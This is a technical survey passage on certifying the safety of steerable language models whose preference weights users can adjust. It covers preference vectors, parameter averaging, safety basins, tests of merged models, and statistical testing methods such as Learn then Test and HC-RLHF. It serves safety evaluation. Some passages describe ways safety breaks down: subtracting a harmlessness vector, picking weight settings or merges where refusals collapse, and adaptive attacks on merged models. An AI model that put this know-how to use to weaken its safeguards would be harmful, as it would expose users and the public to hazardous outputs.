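In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) adjust the network's parameters directly. They train one model to prefer harmless responses and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer harmful ones. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a "preference vector" for harmlessness. They make a helpfulness vector in the same way, then add both vectors to a base model. Each vector is multiplied by a coefficient that the user can change within seconds.

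These coefficients needn't sum to one, so they aren't preference weights. A floor on the harmlessness coefficient would offer little protection if a user could raise the helpfulness coefficient without limit, so a provider would need to cap that too. The provider would also have to forbid negative values, since subtracting the harmlessness vector moves the model towards the one trained to prefer harm.

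The main comparison sets both coefficients to 1. At that setting, the harmlessness score was 3.6 on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 3.3 on an eight-billion-parameter one and 2.5 on Mistral-7B. Someone who had tested this setting only on the smaller Llama model would have expected too high a score on Mistral-7B. Liang and colleagues report that helpfulness and harmlessness shift smoothly as the coefficients change, but a score that changes smoothly can still fall over part of the range.

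In their results, the safety ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. On the smallest model, Safe RLHF had the best harmlessness score of the five methods according to its own cost model, at 5.0, but the worst according to Perspective API, a service that rates text for toxicity. The cost model and a toxicity filter measure different things, so a certificate has to state which measure S(w) is based on.

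Karouzos and Aletras test monotonicity more directly by counting reversals. On harmlessness, LambdaMix, their set of jointly trained adapters, had fewer reversals than a prompt-conditioned model. But even if a model showed no reversals across eleven settings, harmlessness could still dip between two of them, over a range of weights narrower than 0.1.

### Looking for the worst setting

A test with only harmlessness and helpfulness can't reveal an unsafe compromise between two other goals, like the one in the three-goal counterexample. Lee and colleagues' triangle, which adds humour as a third goal, is better suited to finding one, but they evaluated it at only 13 points. If an unsafe patch covers 3% of the permitted region, as in the counterexample, 13 random points there would all miss it about two times in three.

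Many papers on steerable models also summarize their results across the whole range of weights in one number. A common choice is hypervolume, which for two goals is the area of reward combinations that at least one setting matches or beats. The model from He and colleagues had a hypervolume of 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 8.9 to 9.3 for the other methods.

Hypervolume depends only on a method's best trade-offs, so adding another setting can never reduce it, however unsafe that setting is. He and colleagues also report the average distance between results as a measure of diversity, and a single setting with very poor harmlessness could improve that score. These measures suit a designer who wants a wide choice of good models, but a safety test needs the lowest value of S(w) in the permitted region.

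Average reward scores can also hide a few dangerous responses at any one weight. Counting violations is more informative, but a small sample can still miss rare failures. The therapy model gave no medical advice in its 20 test conversations, but even if it gave such advice in 5% of conversations on average, a sample of 20 would contain no examples about 36% of the time.

Cost helps explain why the grids are so sparse. Huang and colleagues estimate that their main training run would cost about $700 at public prices, mostly for the judge model. Eleven separate runs would cost about $7,700, not counting repeats to check whether a dip was real. A preference-conditioned model makes a fine grid much cheaper, because each extra weight adds only the cost of generating and judging responses.

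None of these experiments directly tests a region with a safety floor. Some of their data can be reused, because eight of He and colleagues' eleven settings have a safety weight of 0.3 or more. But their model was also trained at the three lower settings, with targets that encouraged less harmless responses, so its results can't show how a model trained only inside the region would behave. They could still inform a decision to clamp an ordinary model.

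### Which weights to train on inside a region

Developers who train a model inside a region must still decide how often to use each permitted weight. This choice matters, as Lee and colleagues' experiments showed when the range between humour and helpfulness collapsed. A model with a collapsed range might be easy to certify, because its safety hardly changes with the weights, but it would give users little reason to adjust them.

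Uniform sampling only partly solves the problem, because it draws few weights close to any given corner. With three goals, only 1% of draws give a particular goal at least 90% of the weight above the floor. With five goals, only 0.01% do. A developer who relies on tests at the corners would therefore be testing the settings with the least training nearby. Giving the corners extra probability, as Panacea does on the full simplex, makes more sense here because users can now select the corners.

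The edge at the floor also needs extra training. If users' requests are spread evenly over the full triangle, the floor is 0.3, and the provider clamps by rescaling, about 51% of requests end up with a safety weight of exactly 0.3. Uniform sampling inside the region would put only about 14% of the training draws within 0.05 of that edge, so the most common settings, which are probably also the least safe, would get relatively little training.

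A simple remedy is to draw some weights from the corners, many from the edge at the floor, and the rest from the interior. The developer can also choose weights adversarially, by finding settings where the current model does badly and training more on those. This can make safety worse if the developer measures how badly the model does by its weighted sum. In the three-goal counterexample, the unsafe response has the best weighted sum at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so more training there would make the model choose that response more reliably.

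The search should look for low values of S(w) instead. If a failure comes from too little training at a given weight, more training there can fix it. If S(w) stays below the threshold no matter how long the model trains at that weight, the objective probably favours the unsafe response, and the developer has to raise the floor or remove that part of the region.

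## Experiments that average the parameters of trained models

With parameter interpolation, a developer trains a model for each corner of the region and serves averages of their parameters at all other points in it. Safety tests at the corners also cover these averaged models only if averaging preserves safety.

### The hypothesis behind averaging

In their 2023 work on rewarded soups, Rame and colleagues started from a working hypothesis about averaged networks. Let θ₁, …, θ_N be the parameters of N models trained on different rewards from the same starting point, and let R_k(θ) be the average of reward k for the model with parameters θ. The mixing proportions λ₁, …, λ_N are non-negative and sum to one. For all such proportions and every reward k, the hypothesis is

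R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

In words, the averaged model earns at least the average of what the separate models earn. This property is a form of linear mode connectivity. If it held for true safety, S, and every corner model met the threshold τ, the whole region would be safe:

S(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁S(θ₁) + … + λ_N S(θ_N)

≥ λ₁τ + … + λ_Nτ = τ

The hypothesis is stronger than needed here, since the average only has to be as safe as the least safe corner. The extra strength would help when one of the models is unsafe. Suppose a helpfulness specialist has a safety value of 0.60, a safety specialist has 0.99, and the threshold is 0.95. The straight line between the two values reaches 0.95 when the safety specialist's share is about 0.90, so requiring at least that share would be enough.

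Rame and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training two models, averaging their parameters in mixing proportions from 0 to 1, and comparing each averaged model's scores with the straight line between the two original models' scores. For text, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, answer questions from the Stack Exchange websites, write film reviews and act as an assistant. For summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The reward models for the other text tasks all judged whether an answer was adequate. For image captions, the rewards measured similarity to captions written by people. On the text tasks, the averaged models scored above the straight line. With four reward models for the assistant, they reported testing only the equal mixture, which is a single point inside the region.

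These rewards measure quality, and a result about quality can be evidence against safety. The hypothesis can't hold for both a score and its negative unless the averaged models' scores lie exactly on the straight line. For example, if averaging raises a model's accuracy on chemistry questions above the line, including on questions about making poisons, then a safety score that penalises correct answers to the poison questions falls below the line.

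Rame and colleagues also prove that the hypothesis holds approximately in a simplified setting where the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters. They argue that the quadratic form is a reasonable approximation when the fine-tuned models stay close together. A reward shaped like the top of a smooth hill lies above the straight line between any two points on it. Experiments are needed to determine whether safety has that shape.

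### Averages that reproduce trained trade-offs

Averaging can perform nearly as well as training a separate model for each preference weight. Rame and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries by measuring the area between each method's trade-off curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and separate training 1.186.

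Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found a similar match in a more controlled experiment. They trained models to solve programming-contest problems under rewards of increasing strictness. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with short inputs, where even slow methods finish in time, and the strictest required it to pass every test. On hard problems, stricter rewards barely changed the share of problems solved, but fewer programs ran out of time or memory, and more crashed or gave wrong answers.

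When Zheng and colleagues averaged a loosely trained model with a strictly trained one, the failures shifted smoothly along the same curve as in separately trained models, at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. However, the two averaged models were unusually similar, since they shared a starting point and a set of training tasks and differed only in how many tests the reward included. Corner models trained for helpfulness, warmth and safety differ in more ways, so averaging them mixes several changes.

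Results on individual problems also changed a lot while the average stayed steady. The models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every mixing proportion, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some, including proportions below 0 and above 1. Some of this variation is luck, because each model made only ten attempts per problem. But the overlap in solved problems fell from more than 80% between neighbouring proportions to about 55% between the most distant ones, and luck alone wouldn't make the overlap depend on distance. If safety behaves similarly, S could stay level across a region while the prompts that trigger unsafe responses change. A developer who fixed every failure found at the corners could then still have others inside the region.

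With proportions outside 0 to 1, as far as −0.5 and 1.5, the models solved about as many problems as they did within that range, and their failures kept shifting in the same direction. A user who could give a model specialized in safety a negative proportion might therefore get a fluent model that is less safe than any of the models being averaged.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, average the parameters of two specialist models to create traffic scenarios that test self-driving cars. The user sets how strongly another vehicle should provoke a collision or near miss, and how closely it should keep to ordinary driving. The specialists train on opposing mixtures of these goals, with weights of w* and 1 − w*. If w* is 0.8, each goal has a weight of at least 0.2 in both specialists, much as it would if a developer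 set a minimum for each weight and trained specialists at the corners of the resulting region.

A path that goes through a building is invalid however well it scores on the weighted goals. Training ranks every valid path above every invalid one and uses the weighted goals only to rank valid paths against each other. A developer could treat safety the same way, but the averaged models would still need their own safety tests, because two specialists can each learn to prefer valid paths without their average doing so. Nie and colleagues' system generates several paths from the averaged model and keeps the one that scores best under the user's weights, so the quality of the final scenarios isn't direct evidence that the averaged model itself prefers valid paths. Their theoretical case for averaging again rests on linear mode connectivity.

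A close match to separately trained models is not always good for safety. The second working hypothesis behind rewarded soups is that the averages cover all the best trade-offs, meaning those where no reward can improve without a loss on another. In the earlier three-goal counterexample under exact optimisation, the unsafe response u is one of these trade-offs, but the specialists for all three goals give safe responses. Under the first hypothesis, every average of these specialists must be perfectly safe, so none can produce u. The two hypotheses can't both be true in that example, so averaging either misses a trade-off that some users would want or reproduces an unsafe compromise.

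### Averaging an aligned model with its base

The most detailed safety measurements come from a study of a different problem. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged base models, which have only had general training on text, with versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. They wanted to reduce the overconfidence that this later training causes. Because averaging might also weaken safety, they tested a Gemma model and a Qwen model at nine proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. They used ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, which measures accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer. Some of their results were:

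| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hu and colleagues claim that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They reason that a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public, but this doesn't establish how the merged model behaves. Their own measurements are evidence against the claim. On ToxiGen, all nine Qwen merges scored below the base model. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges did worse than both models they came from.

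The merges that did worse than the base model were at most 2.6 points worse, and the results have no error bars. Neighbouring merges are also nearly the same network, so nine results in one direction are weaker evidence than nine independent ones. But the WMDP results fit how averaging generally affects accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the Gemma merge at 0.4 scored about 44%, compared with 42% for the base model and 40% for the instruction-tuned one. A merge that answers more questions correctly overall may well answer more hazardous ones correctly too.

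The ToxiGen results depart much further from the hypothesis behind rewarded soups. At a proportion of 0.9, the straight line gives 82.1 for Gemma and 80.6 for Qwen, but the merges scored 58.2 and 58.1. Moving a tenth of the way back towards the base model removed about two thirds of Gemma's safety gain from instruction training and all of Qwen's.

This doesn't show that two safe models can average to an unsafe one, because the base models had low ToxiGen scores to begin with. They also aren't specialists trained on separate rewards. Gemma's score barely changes between 0 and 0.5, and those models may be giving almost the same answer to every test item, in which case the test wouldn't detect smaller changes in behaviour. Still, a developer who tested only the instruction-tuned models and assumed that close neighbours were about as safe would have been badly wrong. Hu and colleagues say that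 any merge needs rigorous safety testing before use.

### Safety basins and the line between two models

An earlier study, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), found that safety varied much less near an aligned model. Peng, Chen and colleagues interpolated between the base and chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and measured how often the resulting models complied with 80 harmful requests. Safety stayed at the same level near the chat model. They identified refusals by searching for keywords, but this method sometimes misclassified responses. For example, some of the base model's responses counted as refusals only because they repeated the safety instructions in its prompt.

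Peng and colleagues then changed the parameters of four aligned models in random directions, scaling the change to the size of the parameters in each layer. The models stayed as safe as before when the changes were small, but beyond a certain distance their safety collapsed abruptly. They call the region within that distance a "safety basin". The models' general abilities had no such stable region and declined gradually as the changes grew.

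Random changes to a model's parameters give little evidence that all the corners and their averages share one basin, even though models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay close together. In a network with n parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about √(2/(πn)), where 0 means that they are at right angles. For seven billion parameters, this is roughly 0.00001. A random direction is just as close to being at right angles to the line between two given corners, so a random step of length 1 moves the model only about 0.00001 along that line.

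Training moves a model in the few directions that change its behaviour. Peng and colleagues used the line between the initial and final models to plot the path of a fine-tuning run, because a random direction would have missed nearly all of the movement.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how much the effect of a parameter change depends on its direction. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and one size of change, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its safety score intact. Testing 44 random directions is enough for such a bound if they all pass, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. But the bound only covers directions drawn at random, and the line between two trained corners isn't random. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, even a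 small step destroyed all the abilities they tested.

The directions produced by fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The safe stretch towards an official, further-trained version of the same Qwen model was about as long as in a random direction. The flat area was narrower and its edge sharper towards a version fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset. Safety collapsed quickly towards a version trained for ten steps on harmful examples, while the model's other abilities remained.

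Even if both corners lie in the same basin, their average may fall outside it if the basin is curved like a banana. This can't happen in an ellipsoid, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points, however thin it is in some directions.

A basin's sharp edge also weakens the argument for averaging, which assumes smooth rewards. Chen and colleagues found basins mainly on tests that mark each answer as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. When they used the probabilities that the model assigned to answers, the landscape was smooth. A quadratic approximation might therefore describe those probabilities well but miss the point where refusals stop. A sharp edge also weakens the earlier bound for testing a grid of averages, because it greatly increases the constant that limits how fast scores can change.

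Peng and colleagues measured safety as they moved a model's parameters in random directions, and also plotted it across a plane through three related models. The plane is more useful here, because a developer with three corner models could plot safety across the permitted triangle between them. A grid with steps of 0.05 has 231 points, so testing 80 prompts at each would take 18,480 responses and no further training.

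### Safety tests on merged models

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, cite earlier findings that a merged model can be unsafe even when each component is safe. Developers therefore have to test the averaged models directly, and the result can depend on the kind of test.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested models made by adding a mathematics skill or an uncensored model's behaviour to an aligned base. They gave every merged model a fixed set of harmful prompts, and ran adaptive tests, in which an attacker adjusts the prompts to the model, on a smaller selection. Two of the base models scored similarly on the fixed prompts, as did their mathematics merges, but under adaptive testing one base and its merges were much less safe than the other. On a third base, which was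 already weak, the two kinds of test agreed.

Before the experiment, Ma and colleagues decided to report a uniform gap between fixed-prompt and adaptive test scores only if the average gap was large enough. The gap varied too much between base models, so they concluded instead that fixed-prompt scores don't predict how a model will do under adaptive testing. The weakness was often present in the base model before merging. The adaptive scores are rough because each is based on 50 harmful behaviours. For one merge with a measured failure rate of 28%, the 95% confidence interval was 17% to 42%.

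Inherited weaknesses are a particular problem for a region that relies on parameter interpolation, because all its corner models have to come from the same starting model. If that model has a weakness that fixed prompts miss, every corner and every average may share it, and a map of S based on those prompts would show the whole region as safe.

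## Statistical methods for certifying a region of weights

A certificate covers every weight in the permitted region but is based on a finite number of test responses. A developer can start with a single weight, extend the result to a list of weights, and then account for the untested weights between them. In the calculations below, S(w) is the share of responses at weight w that are safe, so a threshold of 0.99 allows an unsafe rate of up to 1%. The calculations assume that the judge labels every response correctly and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

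### One weight

Suppose the developer draws n prompts at random from those that users send, generates one response to each at weight w, and finds no unsafe responses. If the true unsafe rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 responses with none unsafe support an unsafe rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 such responses.

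The 95% confidence level means that a model with an unsafe rate above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A model that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on what share of the models submitted for testing were unsafe.

The prompts must also be independent. Thirty responses to each of ten prompts can't replace 300 prompts, because repeated responses don't show how the model handles other prompts.

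A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing this test by producing at least one unsafe response in 299. By testing more prompts, the developer can allow one failure in 473 responses, two in 628, or 20 in 3,000 at the same confidence. A model with a true rate of 0.1% will almost never produce more than 20 unsafe responses in 3,000.

### Many weights

Repeating the test at many weights increases the chance that at least one unsafe weight passes. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, give the example of 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

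Their monograph is built around Learn then Test, a framework Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2021. It applies to settings that change how a finished model behaves, including the preference weights of a preference-conditioned model. The developer fixes a finite list of settings and a limit on the risk, such as an unsafe rate of 1%, then runs the model on fresh data at each setting and calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the results would be if the risk were above the limit. With a 1% limit, 299 responses without a failure give a p-value just under 0.05.

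A correction for multiple testing then determines which p-values are low enough for their settings to join the certified subset. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in that subset meets the limit, where δ is the error rate the developer has chosen. Users can pick any setting in the subset for any reason, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. If no setting passes, the developer has no certified settings to offer.

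The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides δ equally among the weights. With 41 weights and δ = 0.05, each weight must pass at an error rate of about 0.0012, which requires 668 failure-free responses instead of 299.

A developer can skip the correction for multiple testing by fixing the region in advance and certifying it only if every listed weight passes. An unsafe region is then certified only if all of its unsafe weights pass, and the chance of that is at most 5% because each unsafe weight has at most a 5% chance of passing. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use the same reasoning when one setting has to meet several limits. They take the largest of its p-values, so the setting passes only if it passes the test for each limit. A correction is needed only if the developer wants to discard the weights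 that fail and keep the rest.

Fixed-sequence testing also lets the developer certify part of the list without dividing δ among the weights. The developer orders the weights before seeing the test data, tests each one in turn at the full error rate δ, and stops at the first failure. The certificate covers every weight before that failure. It can include an unsafe weight only if the first unsafe weight in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

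The natural order for testing preference weights is to start with all the weight on safety and gradually reduce it. With three goals, the developer can test every combination of helpfulness and tone weights at a safety weight of 0.98 before moving to 0.96, and so on. In the earlier three-goal counterexample, this sequence would stop at a safety weight of 0.28, where equal weights on helpfulness and tone produce the unsafe response. The developer could then certify the tested combinations with safety weights of 0.30 or more, so the test results would determine the floor.

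If the test at each weight allows no failures, one unlucky failure also stops the sequence. If the true unsafe rate were 0.1% everywhere and the developer tested 299 fresh prompts at each weight, the sequence would pass only about three weights on average. With 3,000 prompts per weight and 20 failures allowed, it would almost never stop early. The developer can reuse the same prompts at every weight, because neither fixed-sequence testing nor Bonferroni's correction requires the tests to be independent.

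### Choosing what to test

When there are many settings and no obvious order in which to test them, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues' Pareto Testing uses one part of the data to find the settings with the best trade-offs and rank them by how likely they are to pass. It then runs a fixed-sequence test in that order on the other part. Using the same data for both steps would favour settings that did well by chance.

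Pareto Testing was developed to speed up language models by skipping layers, parts of layers or words of the input, while limiting the loss of accuracy. It looks for one good setting, so it ignores any setting that is worse than another on every measure. A preference region contains many such settings, and users could select them. A provider could use Pareto Testing to certify a menu of weights, but not all the weights between them.

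*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to a problem closer to preference weights. One of the settings it tunes is the weight on a fairness term in the training objective, so each new value requires training another model. The method uses the size of the test set and the required limit to work out which results are both useful and likely to pass, and concentrates the search there. The final test still uses separate data. This could help a developer who needs a separate model for each weight and can train only a few.

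Farzaneh and Simeone also describe more recent variants. One uses a graph to represent what the developer already knows about which settings are more reliable. Another, adaptive Learn then Test, collects data gradually and uses the results so far to choose which setting to test next. The developer can stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee. With the ordinary test, a developer who keeps adding prompts until a setting passes will certify too many unsafe settings.

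Another option in the monograph controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of certified settings that are unreliable. This is less strict and unsuitable for a safety region. If the developer certifies 800 weights at a rate of 5%, up to 40 of them could be unsafe on average. Those 40 might lie along the floor, where a clamp moves many users' weights.

### Between the tested weights

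A user may ask for a safety weight of 0.31 when the developer has tested only 0.30 and 0.32. Certifying 0.31 requires a limit on how fast S can change with the weight. The constant L is this limit in Liu and colleagues' bound for a grid. For an ideally trained model, the KL penalty provides such a limit.

Assume that the model is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and S is the average of the safety reward used in training. Moving a small amount of weight, t, from goal i to goal j adds t(r_j − r_i)/β to the exponent for each response. The covariance formula used earlier for two goals then gives

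dS/dt = Cov(r_s, r_j − r_i)/β

A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a quantity that stays within an interval is at most half the interval's length. For r_s, which lies between 0 and 1, it is at most 1/2. For r_j − r_i, which lies between −1 and 1, it is at most 1. Therefore

|dS/dt| ≤ 1/(2β)

This holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts.

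With β = 0.1, S changes by at most 5 per unit of weight moved. If the grid has steps of 0.02, every point along an edge of the region is within 0.01 of a tested weight, so S is at most 0.05 lower there than at the tested weight. If tests establish that S is at least 0.99 at every grid point, it is at least 0.94 along the edges. The centre of a triangle in the grid is further from any tested weight, so S could be about 0.07 lower there. With five goals, the difference can reach 0.12.

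The bound is too loose to certify a region from its corners. In the KL-penalised version of the three-goal counterexample, moving 0.4 of weight from one goal to another raised the unsafe share from 6% to 62%. The bound allows S to fall by 2 over that distance, which is no restriction because S lies between 0 and 1.

The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of goals. With a floor of 0.2, users have 0.8 to distribute, or 40 steps of 0.02. The table shows how many failure-free responses are needed to support an unsafe rate below 1% at every grid point, with 95% confidence overall.

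| Goals | Grid points | Total responses if every point must pass | Total responses with Bonferroni's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 12,259 (299 each) | 27,388 (668 each) |
| 3 | 861 | 257,439 (299 each) | 836,031 (971 each) |
| 5 | 135,751 | about 41 million (299 each) | about 200 million (1,475 each) |

Bonferroni's correction raises the number of responses needed per point only slowly as points are added, so the total number of responses grows mainly with the number of points. Reducing the possible drop along an edge from 0.05 to 0.01 requires steps of 0.004, or 20,301 points for three goals. A weaker KL penalty can also make S steeper, so halving β requires halving the step to keep the same possible drop.

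With only two goals, an ideally trained model may not need to be tested on a grid of weights. Suppose training scores safety as 1 or 0 and helpfulness between 0 and 1. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability p, and its safe responses are on average D points more helpful than its unsafe ones, then raising the safety weight changes S at a rate of p(1 − p)(1 − D)/β. Since D can't exceed 1, S never falls as the safety weight rises, so a test at the lowest allowed safety weight covers every higher one.

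All these results depend on the formula for exact solutions, and nobody has established a comparable limit for trained networks. Peng and colleagues found that refusals can collapse abruptly as parameters change, and decoding-time combination can switch to a different token after a tiny change in weight. The developer could measure the steepest change between neighbouring grid points, but a steeper one could lie between them, so for a real model, testing a grid of weights certifies only the points tested.

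The provider can avoid this problem by rounding each request to the nearest weight that the developer has tested. With steps of 0.02, few users would notice the rounding. Rounding must come after the clamp and must never produce a weight outside the region.

A certificate needs less testing if it bounds the unsafe rate averaged over users rather than at every weight. The developer draws a new weight for each test prompt from the distribution of weights that reach the model after clamping. If 299 prompt-weight pairs produce no unsafe response, the overall unsafe rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, however many goals there are. But the unsafe rate could still be 50% at settings that 1% of users choose, and anyone looking for harmful answers could select those settings deliberately.

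### Serving a few fixed models

Rounding still leaves 861 weights to test. Kim and colleagues' compact portfolios, the small sets of models discussed earlier, reduce the testing further because each user gets one of the stored models, whichever has the best weighted sum under their weights. Kim and colleagues note that human review and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are expensive, so a short list keeps the cost down. They also suggest offering the list as presets to users who can't say what weights they want.

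A finite menu is easier to certify because the developer can test every model on it. With four models, Bonferroni's correction requires 437 failure-free responses from each, or 1,748 in total. As long as the provider serves each model unchanged, the developer doesn't need to know how fast S changes or whether the corners are representative.

The portfolio's guarantee covers only the weighted sum, not safety, and allows a percentage error plus a fixed amount. The proof also limits the length of the list, but the limit is very loose. With three goals, a percentage error of up to 20% and a grid that treats weights below 0.05 coarsely, it allows about 99,000 models. The method finds short lists in practice because it trains a new model only when the existing ones don't cover a weight, then removes any that have become redundant.

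This last step could reduce safety. If two models cover the same users equally well, the algorithm may keep the less safe one, because safety is only one part of the sum. A developer could instead test all the candidates for safety and discard those that fail before removing redundant ones. Some users might get a model further from their ideal trade-off, but the safety certificate would still hold.

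### A safety test at the end of training

The methods described so far certify models after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes HC-RLHF, which during training prepares a model for its final test. It extends Safe RLHF and begins by splitting the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.

During training, HC-RLHF maximises helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on cost:

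average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ_c

Here τ_c is the limit on average cost, and K grows when the developer asks for more confidence or has fewer prompts. Ordinary training would target an average cost just within the limit, and the resulting model would often fail a test that includes a margin for error. The cost is also measured repeatedly on the same prompts during training, which makes the model look safer than it is. The extra term compensates for both problems.

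The final test generates responses to the safety set and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation/√m

where m is the number of responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If costs had a standard deviation of 10, then with 4,000 responses and 90% confidence the margin would be about 0.2. If the upper bound is within the limit, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model or collect more data.

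The paper proves that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples, and that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Returning no model counts as safe, so the method could meet this guarantee without producing anything useful.

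The first experiment tested the guarantee on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with δ = 0.1. The method returned a safe model in all 30 trials, each with a training set of 1,000 prompts. If it actually returned unsafe models 10% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent trials would be about 4%. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent.

The second experiment used a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF met all but the two strictest. Each limit was tested with only one run. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

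A cost limit of zero has a less clear meaning in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF learns costs only from comparisons and not from labels of harmful and harmless responses. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so zero no longer marks the boundary between harmful and harmless. A developer would have to find a suitable limit by having people label responses.

HC-RLHF certifies one model. To certify a region, the developer would have to run the safety test at each weight, and either correct for the number of tests or require every weight to pass. Failed attempts also count toward the number of tests. If a developer retrained until a model passed, making up to ten attempts that were each just over the limit and testing each on fresh data at δ = 0.1, an unsafe model would pass about 65% of the time.

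### Means, failure rates and tails

HC-RLHF limits the mean cost, while the 299-response test limits the failure rate. A developer might also want to limit the tail, meaning how bad the worst responses are. These measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose harmful responses cost more than zero, and each model writes 1,000 responses:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | 990 at −1, 10 at 50 | 950 at −1, 50 at 1 |
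| Mean cost | −0.49 | −0.90 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 5% |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% | 9.2 | 1 |

Model A fails less often than Model B, but its failures are severe. Model A would therefore do better under a certificate for the failure rate, and Model B would do better under one for the mean or the tail.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice matters in training. Its method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. It sorts both sets of costs from lowest to highest and rewards the model for having lower costs at the same ranks. The developer sets each rank's weight. Equal weights target the mean. Putting all the weight on one rank targets a quantile (the cost that a given share of responses stays below), and putting it on the highest ranks targets the tail.

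One experiment compared several trained versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with Safe RLHF, using the cost model as judge. The version that targeted the tail of the cost distribution gave safe responses 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF. It had lower costs in the tail but a higher mean cost, so a certificate based on the mean would have favoured Safe RLHF despite its larger share of unsafe responses. The reward model rated the tail-focused version less helpful than Safe RLHF. The version that targeted one quantile averaged 88% safe responses and varied widely across three training runs.

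RAD provides no statistical certificate. Its training constraint requires a minimum total improvement over the reference model but allows higher costs at some ranks. The proof of a lower mean or tail cost holds only if these increases are smaller than the required improvement, and Chittepu and colleagues report just that the increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

Certifying a quantile of the cost is no harder than certifying a failure rate, because if at most 1% of responses have a cost above zero, the 99th percentile of cost is at most zero. Certifying the average cost of the worst 1% of responses is harder because few test responses fall in that group, only about three in a test of 299. A model could also give a catastrophic response once in a million times, so the developer must assume a maximum cost before any finite test can bound that average.

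### A dial that is safer by design

Many of the difficulties with preference weights arise because S can fall when the safety weight rises. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) avoids this by adjusting a threshold, λ, instead of a weight. Its system has a Primary model, which might be the more helpful one, and a Guardian, which can be a more cautious model or a human expert. For each question, the Primary scores a finite list of candidate answers, and the system keeps those within λ points of the highest score. If only one remains, the system returns it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses from the remaining answers.

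A larger λ keeps more candidates and so gives the Guardian more choice. The loss is the difference between the Guardian's score for its favourite among all the candidates and its score for the best one that remains. Adding candidates can never increase this loss. To set the dial, the provider measures the average loss on n past questions, and picks the smallest λ that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] × average loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

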